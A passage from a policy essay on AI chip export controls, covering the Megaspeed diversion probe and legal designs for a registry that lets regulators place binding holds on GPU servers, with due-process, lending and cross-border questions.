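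Fleet Intelligence would not show Buyer A who owned the 64 servers in any case. Nvidia offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so an account shows who installed the software. If the servers were transferred to a new owner but stayed in their racks, and the same operator kept running the software, the dashboard would look the same. If Buyer A moved them to its own account, the change would at least give a registry a reason to ask for the contract.

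### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

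Foster supports the bill and the association opposes it, so neither is neutral. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence of whether the software can work. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, the company announced that it would make location software compulsory for foreign customers, which would be odd if the software could not work.

Both sides may be partly right, because the bill's options range from regular inventories, which need no new technology, to a chip that signals its location when it comes online. The committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The association's doubts are more reasonable if they are about whether a location signal can be trusted when the chip's holder wants to deceive. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties between rival states are also the least developed.

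A hold falls between these cases. The Owner may be uncooperative, but an agency in the same country can send inspectors, and send them sooner if a failure is unexplained. It does not need a signal that a foreign government would be unable to defeat. Foster's next proposal would be more demanding. He wants advanced GPUs to require an operating licence, verified before the chip can connect, so a mistaken check could stop an honest owner's machines from working.

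### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware cites research by the non-profit C4ADS linking it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted some of its chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In October 2026 Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the company, saying, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (The Standard, *Nvidia's Huang says dealings with firm in US spy probe were 'normal'*). Nvidia added that earlier allegations had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year" (Asianet Newsable, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*).

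The US government was not satisfied. It had begun an inquiry in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reports that BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025 and that the Justice Department then led a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which bars it from buying advanced American chips without a licence. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the reason as a "significant risk" of present or future diversion, which falls short of a finding that Megaspeed had diverted anything.

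Huang was more cautious at the Senate hearing on 3 December, saying that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking into the possibility. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Nvidia could still have counted every chip later or by another method, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did because the October remark included no date or method.

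Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang must have counted "with his eyes closed", because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Bloomberg's report connects the Shanghai site to Megaspeed's founder and one of the company's service providers, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there. If another company bought the GB300 rack, the rack would never have been on the list that Nvidia counted, so the count could be right even if the rack was smuggled.

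Even a perfect count by Nvidia, with a complete list of sales and firm proof of each chip's identity, would answer only one of the questions that investigators might ask.

| Question | Would a correct count answer it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Were all the chips sold to Megaspeed at its sites on the day of the count? | Yes | None |
| Did they stay there? | No | Later visits and location checks |
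| Did related companies buy other chips? | No | Dealers' sales records and company registers |
| Who used the computing power? | No | Customer contracts and billing records |
| Who owned the chips, and who controlled Megaspeed? | No | Purchase, loan and shareholder records |

A count also goes out of date. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for tens of thousands of H100s, to another cloud company. Any Megaspeed machines in that building would have had to move, shut down or get a new operator, so a count from 2025 would not show where they are now.

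The question about use may matter most under the remote-access rule, because a Chinese customer can rent chips that never leave Malaysia. Cloud companies already record which hardware each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today, although it covers one provider at a time. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China, and an inspector could not check that by counting chips.

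Nvidia, which did the counting, had earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed and had an obvious interest in finding no problems. After questioning Nvidia's general counsel in December, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. His Republican colleague Brian Mast also criticized the company's controls, but said the lawyer had in many cases described its customers in detail. Nvidia is now appointing a chief compliance officer.

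A registry could use a manufacturer's sales list, which nobody else is likely to have, and send its own inspectors to test it.

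## Legal designs that would make a registry entry bind buyers

Even an accurate registry entry for the Owner's servers has little effect on an innocent buyer until a law or a contract gives it consequences. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for enforcement notices on AI chips that would bind whoever buys them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that auditors could use a ledger of transfers to detect diversion and assign liability for it, which might lead to a smuggler being punished but would not change a later buyer's title. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an international body flag chips, but they do not say how a flag would affect a buyer.

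*OHGOOD* proposes a non-profit register of AI chips that buyers could check. Its entries would be public by default and would note when a chip was lost, stolen or destroyed. A buyer could therefore avoid stolen servers, but the register would not show that a server's rightful owner was under investigation.

The four designs below start from existing laws and published ideas. The last column of the table shows what is new here.

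| Design | Existing law or published idea | Added here |
|---|---|---|
| Binding statute | Aircraft and ship registers, tax liens, California's attachment notices | A regulator's hold on servers, entered by serial number |
| Export-control list | General Prohibition Ten, BIS's lists of aircraft and of Chinese chip models | A list of individual accelerators and servers |
| Private rule | Refusing support for blacklisted chips, a deposit on new chips | One rule for manufacturers, lenders and insurers, triggered by an official hold |
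| Treaty registry | The Cape Town registries, a draft AI treaty with a chip register | Recognition of one country's holds by courts in another |

### A statute that makes an entry binding

Under this design, a legislature would create a hold that attaches to the machines themselves. The agency enters the hold in the registry on day 5 against the serial numbers of all 128 servers and 1,024 accelerators. Anyone who buys the machines later takes them subject to the hold, whether or not they searched the registry. A careful buyer submits the seller's list of serial numbers to the registry before paying and receives a dated certificate of the search result.

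The statute would also have to deal with unregistered sales. Suppose the Owner sold eight servers to another company, Buyer C, on day 3 without either of them telling the registry. If unregistered sales are void, Buyer C owns nothing and has to sue the Owner to get its money back. If they are valid but unprotected, Buyer C owns the eight servers, but the hold of day 5 applies to them as if the Owner still owned them.

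The milder rule is enough for the agency and less harsh on honest companies that file late. It also makes backdating pointless, since a contract dated day 3 that first appears on day 12 cannot defeat the hold. But it requires a register of owners as well as one of holds, and owners of existing chips would need time to enroll. *OHGOOD* suggests that the parties report a transfer within about seven days. Under this kind of rule, a buyer would be wise to register before paying.

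A buyer who pays in stages needs some protection too. If Buyer A pays a quarter of the price on day 4 and discovers the hold on day 9, the statute could let it withdraw and give it a claim on the servers' value for its deposit. English land law goes further by protecting a buyer from new entries for 30 working days after an official search. That would be far too long for servers, because a friendly buyer who searched on day 4 would have six weeks to complete the purchase. A period of one or two days might be reasonable.

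If Buyer A goes ahead with the purchase on day 10 without searching the registry, it owns the 64 servers but has to obey the hold. It must leave them in the Owner's hall or, if it has already moved them, bring them back at its own expense. The agency can ask a court to order this without proving that Buyer A helped the Owner break an injunction, because the statute binds Buyer A as the new owner.

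Buyer A can then try to recover its loss from the Owner. Under section 2-312 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller normally promises that goods are free of any lien or encumbrance the buyer does not know about. Only actual knowledge counts, so if the statute treats the hold as an encumbrance, Buyer A's failure to search the registry should not defeat its claim. Buyer A will recover little if the Owner has no money left.

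Buyer B is in the same position if it buys its 32 servers in the United States, and it can claim against Buyer A. Even if Buyer B got clean title by buying the servers abroad, the agency could still pursue Buyer A for breaking the hold.

### A published list of serial numbers

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) already lists three AI chips that are risky to use, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumes that General Prohibition Ten restricts dealings in them because Huawei probably designed or produced them in violation of US export rules. Before using one of these chips, a company should ask its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised the transfers involved in making it.

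In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), a former assistant secretary of commerce, traces this approach to the list of aircraft flown to Russia. Lichtenbaum writes that BIS had usually applied the prohibition to companies that disclosed their own violations, but with the aircraft list it gave a whole industry the knowledge required for the offence. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to "put the world on notice", according to International Trade Insights.

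A list of models would not work in the example, because listing the H100 would restrict every honest owner of one. A list of individual serial numbers, like the aircraft list, would affect only the machines involved in a violation. It could also cover chips that left the country before anyone noticed a problem. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* left open whether new export guidance could recover chips that had already shipped. Listing those chips would make them harder to resell and maintain, though it would not bring them back.

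BIS could add the Owner's servers to the list without going to court if it found a probable export violation involving them. It should publish the list in the Federal Register, where publication can count as notice. But notice of the list is not quite the same as knowledge of a violation, and criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison for an individual, require wilful conduct. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what Buyer A knew.

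However, a dealer that avoided checking the list would be taking a risk. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that under BIS guidance, warning signs in a sale create a duty to ask questions, and exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

The sale on day 10 would still give Buyer A title. But if Buyer A found the serial numbers on the list on day 9, it would have to cancel the purchase and stop negotiating, because BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also forbids negotiations that facilitate a prohibited dealing. If it found them on day 11, it would own 64 servers that it could not use, sell or have repaired.

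The same restrictions would apply to Buyer B abroad. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can by itself impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but a criminal case needs an indictment and usually extradition. Buyer B could also return the servers to the United States after only notifying BIS, which would be simpler than asking for permission to keep using them. Once returned, the servers would need no further permission under that rule, though any new export would have to comply with the usual rules. Buyer B would lose time and pay for freight, but could resell the servers in the United States.

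### A private rule on support, credit and insurance

Manufacturers, lenders and insurers could agree to check a server's serial numbers in the registry before they support, finance or insure it, and to refuse while an official hold is in force. This would not require a new statute. Only an order from a court or agency should trigger a refusal, because otherwise a competitor could damage a company by making an accusation.

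BIS may already require part of this for some chips. According to Lichtenbaum, its officials have told companies that updating software on computers with the restricted Chinese chips counts as servicing the chips if the software supports their use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this position unclear. If BIS is right, a manufacturer would also have to refuse such updates for any server on an export-control list of serial numbers.

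Under a private rule, Buyer A would get clean title, and the agency could not make it return the servers. But if Buyer A needed a loan, its lender would search the registry on day 9 and refuse the loan. A buyer with cash might not notice the hold until it first asked for support. Buyer B would be in the same position, and either buyer could claim against its seller if the contract promised a working warranty. A lender that ignored the rule would breach its agreement with the other members, who could expel it or claim an agreed penalty.

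A deposit would give cash buyers a reason to search the registry as well. *OHGOOD* proposes a deposit of, say, 5% of a new chip's price, repaid to the chip's current owner in five yearly instalments. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year, so Buyer A would receive $204,800 a year for its 512 accelerators if they were covered. *OHGOOD* would withhold money for inaccurate registrations. The scheme could also suspend payments during a hold, though *OHGOOD* does not propose this. Chips sold before the scheme began, including the Owner's H100s, would carry no deposit.

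Few manufacturers would have to join. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of high-end AI chip sales above 95%. This concentration is also a reason for caution, because Nvidia sells new chips and might benefit from a rule that made used ones less attractive, and companies that jointly refuse to deal with someone can break competition law. The constitutional right to a hearing generally doesn't apply to private companies, so an owner whose servers were wrongly flagged would depend on the scheme's own complaints procedure or an ordinary lawsuit.

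### A treaty registry

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities. Each government would send an international technical body an updated register at least every 90 days and give it at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, domestic or international.

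The 90-day updates could miss both sales in the example. The 14-day notice would be much more useful, because if the Owner decided to sell on day 0, it could not lawfully hand over the servers until day 14, nine days after the agency's hold. But the notice would go to the technical body, not to Buyer A. The provision also seems to be mainly about moving chips, since it deals with routing, custody and receipt. It might therefore not cover a sale that left the servers in their racks.

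A treaty modeled on the Cape Town Convention could make a hold bind buyers. The agency would enter the serial numbers in an international registry that anyone could search, and each participating country would agree that its courts must respect the entry. If Buyer A sold 32 servers to Buyer B in such a country, Buyer B would take them subject to the hold. The agency could then ask a local court to keep the servers in place or order their return. Buyer A would also be bound if its own country had joined.

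In a country outside the treaty, Buyer B's title would depend on local law. The treaty would also need a clear test for which holds it covered. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the newest Cape Town protocol requires the debtor to be in a participating country and the interest to be on the registry. For a regulator's hold, the location of the servers on the day of filing would be a more natural test than the location of the debtor.

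The newest protocol, which covers mining, agricultural and construction equipment, shows how slow this route can be. It opened for signature in November 2019. According to UNIDROIT's *Implementation of the MAC Protocol* (2024), it was not yet in force in April 2024 and still needed a supervisory authority and a registry. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the MAC Protocol* (2026) describes the organisation as still preparing to become that authority and the registry as not yet established. A treaty this slow can still be useful for excavators, which stay in service for decades, but it would probably come too late for most of the AI chips now in use.

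### *Connecticut v. Doehr* and the right to a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how an American agency could restrict a company's property before proving a violation. The leading case on private claimants is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991). John DiGiovanni, who was about to sue Brian Doehr for assault, asked a court to attach Doehr's home for $75,000. His evidence was a statement of five one-sentence paragraphs. A judge approved the attachment two days later, and the sheriff carried it out before Doehr had heard of the order or received the lawsuit.

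The Court held that Connecticut had violated Doehr's right to due process. He could still live in the house, but an attachment makes a property harder to sell, harms the owner's credit and can put an existing mortgage into default. The Court weighed the interests of the claimant and the state against that harm, the risk of a mistake and the value of better safeguards. The risk of a mistake was high, because a judge cannot reliably assess a fight from one side's account. DiGiovanni's interest was weak, because he had no earlier right in the house and did not allege that Doehr was about to sell it.

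An agency's hold would affect the Owner in similar ways, and the agency usually has no earlier right in the servers either. But it has a stronger case than DiGiovanni did for acting before a hearing. Licences, invoices and shipping records can prove many violations, and the Court is more willing to accept a quick decision when documents can settle the matter. The Owner could also move the servers before a hearing took place. In 1974 the Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because its owner could have moved it, but in 1993 it generally required a hearing before the government seized a house, which cannot be moved, for forfeiture.

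The agency should still have to show that this particular owner might sell, using evidence such as an advertisement or a request for quotes. If showing that servers are portable were enough, an agency could skip the hearing in every case.

Courts have accepted weaker safeguards for a lis pendens. In *Diaz v. Paterson* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the state's law against a challenge based on *Doehr*. According to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2008), the owners could still use, rent out and even sell their property, and were entitled to a hearing on the notice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York followed *Diaz* in *Whelan et al v. Pascale et al*, even though the owners said that a notice had prevented them from getting a construction loan.

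A chip registry could therefore have two types of entry. A "warning" would let the Owner sell to a buyer who accepted the hold, and a "block" would forbid any sale or removal. A block would need better evidence and an earlier hearing than a warning. Even a warning might need more safeguards than a lis pendens, because the claimant in a case like *Diaz* asserts a right in the property itself, whereas a regulator often does not.

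### Rules for filing and removal

BIS's temporary denial orders, described in the second section, are a partial model for these safeguards. Under the eCFR's *Temporary denials*, an order made without a hearing must describe the violation BIS fears and explain why there was no hearing. The company can oppose a renewal and ask for a hearing, and it can appeal at any time. An administrative judge then has ten working days to recommend a decision, and a senior official has another five to make it.

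Three weeks is quick for an appeal, but the events in the example take less time than that, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The officials who issue the order and decide the appeal also belong to the department that asked for it. The following rules, assembled from the laws and cases already described, would be safer for a hold on servers.

1. Only an agency named in the statute, or a claimant with a court order, may file.
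2. A judge approves each entry on sworn evidence that identifies the machines, the suspected violation and the risk of a sale.
3. An entry made without a hearing lapses after 14 days unless a judge confirms it at a hearing.
4. A confirmed entry lasts up to 180 days, and each renewal needs another hearing.
5. The Owner, the lender, the building operator and any buyer can ask for a hearing at any time.
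6. The registry deletes an entry automatically when it expires, and within one working day of a court's order or the agency's release.

In the example, a judge approves the entry on day 5 and the agency informs the Owner at once. If no judge has confirmed the entry by day 19, it lapses, and on day 20 Buyer B takes its servers free of the hold. If a judge confirms the entry on day 19, it lasts until day 199 at the latest.

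Security for damages is harder to arrange. Four of the nine justices in *Doehr* thought that a private claimant should have to post a bond even when there was a hearing, but US government agencies are normally exempt from posting security. The statute could instead make the agency pay for losses caused by a wrongful entry. If the 64 servers are worth $10 million on day 5 and lose 2% of their value each month, they will be worth about $8.86 million after six months. A mistaken hold that prevented their sale for that time would cost the Owner about $1.14 million, apart from any loss of credit.

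The registrar should be liable for its own mistakes. The *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* makes the aircraft registrar pay for losses caused by its errors, but not for losses caused by false information that a user supplied. An agency or claimant that files a false entry about servers should pay for the losses it causes.

If the agency only wants money, the Owner should be able to replace the hold with a bank guarantee, as a shipowner can after a ship is arrested.

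### Keeping the registry from becoming a map

A public list of who holds which chips, and where, would help thieves choose targets and would show competitors how much computing power a company has. *OHGOOD* nevertheless favours full transparency, noting that the locations of nuclear reactors are public. But an H100 server is much easier to steal than a reactor, because it fits in a van, and it sells for more than many houses.

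Buyers do not need such a list, because a search by serial number could return only "hold" or "no hold", without the owner, location or reason. If a search returns "hold", the buyer can ask the seller for the case number and read whatever the court has made public. Someone could still search long runs of consecutive serial numbers to estimate how many chips are under holds. To make this harder, the registry could require accounts and limit each user's searches, as long as the limit let Buyer A check its 64 servers and 512 accelerators.

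Even a one-word answer reveals something about an investigation, because the Owner could search for its own servers every morning and would know on day 5 that an agency had acted. An entry cannot both stay secret and warn buyers, so an agency that needs secrecy should obtain a seizure warrant instead. For a registry under the Chip Security Act, Congress or the Commerce Department would also have to make an exception to the confidentiality rule in Huizenga's amendment.

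### Effects on lending

A flag could cut off the Owner's credit before anyone had proved a violation. It could also trigger a default and a forced sale of the servers.

The statute could provide that an entry made without a hearing does not by itself count as a default. It could also preserve the lender's priority and delay repossession for a limited time. Lenders already accept a similar delay in bankruptcy, where an automatic stay stops them from repossessing collateral, though they can ask the court to protect its value. The servers would lose value during the delay, so a lender should be able to ask for regular payments to cover the decline. If a $20 million cluster lost 2% of its value a month, the first monthly payment would be $400,000.

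A reliable registry could make some loans safer. A lender that finances used servers currently has no easy way to learn that a regulator is about to break up or immobilise its collateral. With a quick search by serial number, it could find existing holds before lending, though it would still face the risk of a hold entered after it lends.

### Foreign courts and the border

A foreign court may ignore an American entry and give Buyer B clean title. The United States could try to require every foreign owner to report transfers, but Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for enforcing such a duty on transfers between two foreign organisations. The government could threaten to exclude companies from American supply chains if they refused, but allies would probably object. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical unless the governments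 formally cooperate.

Stopping the 32 servers at the American border would be easier. Someone who exports a used car from the United States must give customs proof of ownership and the car's identification number, generally at least 72 hours before it leaves. A similar rule could apply to used AI servers, though nobody seems to have proposed it. Exporters already file shipment details electronically and receive a transaction number when the system accepts them. If they also had to enter serial numbers, the system could refuse a shipment that included a server under a hold.

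Buyer A could lie about the numbers, and customs officers could open only some of the crates. But the lie would be a false statement to the government, which is usually easier to prove than knowledge of someone else's violation. Under this rule, an honest Buyer A would discover the hold before its servers left, and Buyer B could insist on proof of export clearance before paying.

### Blocking a sale and stopping use

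A hold on title blocks a sale but does not stop the machines from running. The Owner could keep all 128 servers in their racks, obey the registry entry and continue to train the AI model that prompted the investigation. The hold preserves evidence and keeps the cluster within reach of a later court order, but the agency needs a separate order to stop the training. That order should go to whoever controls the computing, such as the Owner, its cloud tenant or the building operator.

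Stopping use is usually much more expensive for the Owner than blocking a sale. If the 1,024 accelerators rent for an assumed $2 an hour each, shutting them down costs about $49,000 a day in lost revenue. Blocking the sale of the whole $20 million cluster costs about $13,000 a day if the cluster loses 2% of its value a month, and almost nothing if the Owner had no plans to sell. A court should therefore expect stronger evidence of danger before it stops the machines than before it blocks a sale.

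A technical shutdown would not depend on a buyer's knowledge or a foreign court's cooperation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic licences that each unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets a new one. Bill Foster argued in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that the government needs a way to detect and disable diverted chips. Withholding such a licence could disable Buyer B's 32 servers in Malaysia, where a notice might have no legal effect, but the H100s in the example were not built for this. A shutdown would also hurt an innocent Buyer B more, and whoever issued the licences could face political pressure to withhold them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics of location checks,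 a milder measure, compare them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal to give the government a back door into encrypted communications. Supporters of the checks reply that owners can already disable a stolen iPhone remotely, but that comparison is weaker for a shutdown controlled by someone other than the owner.
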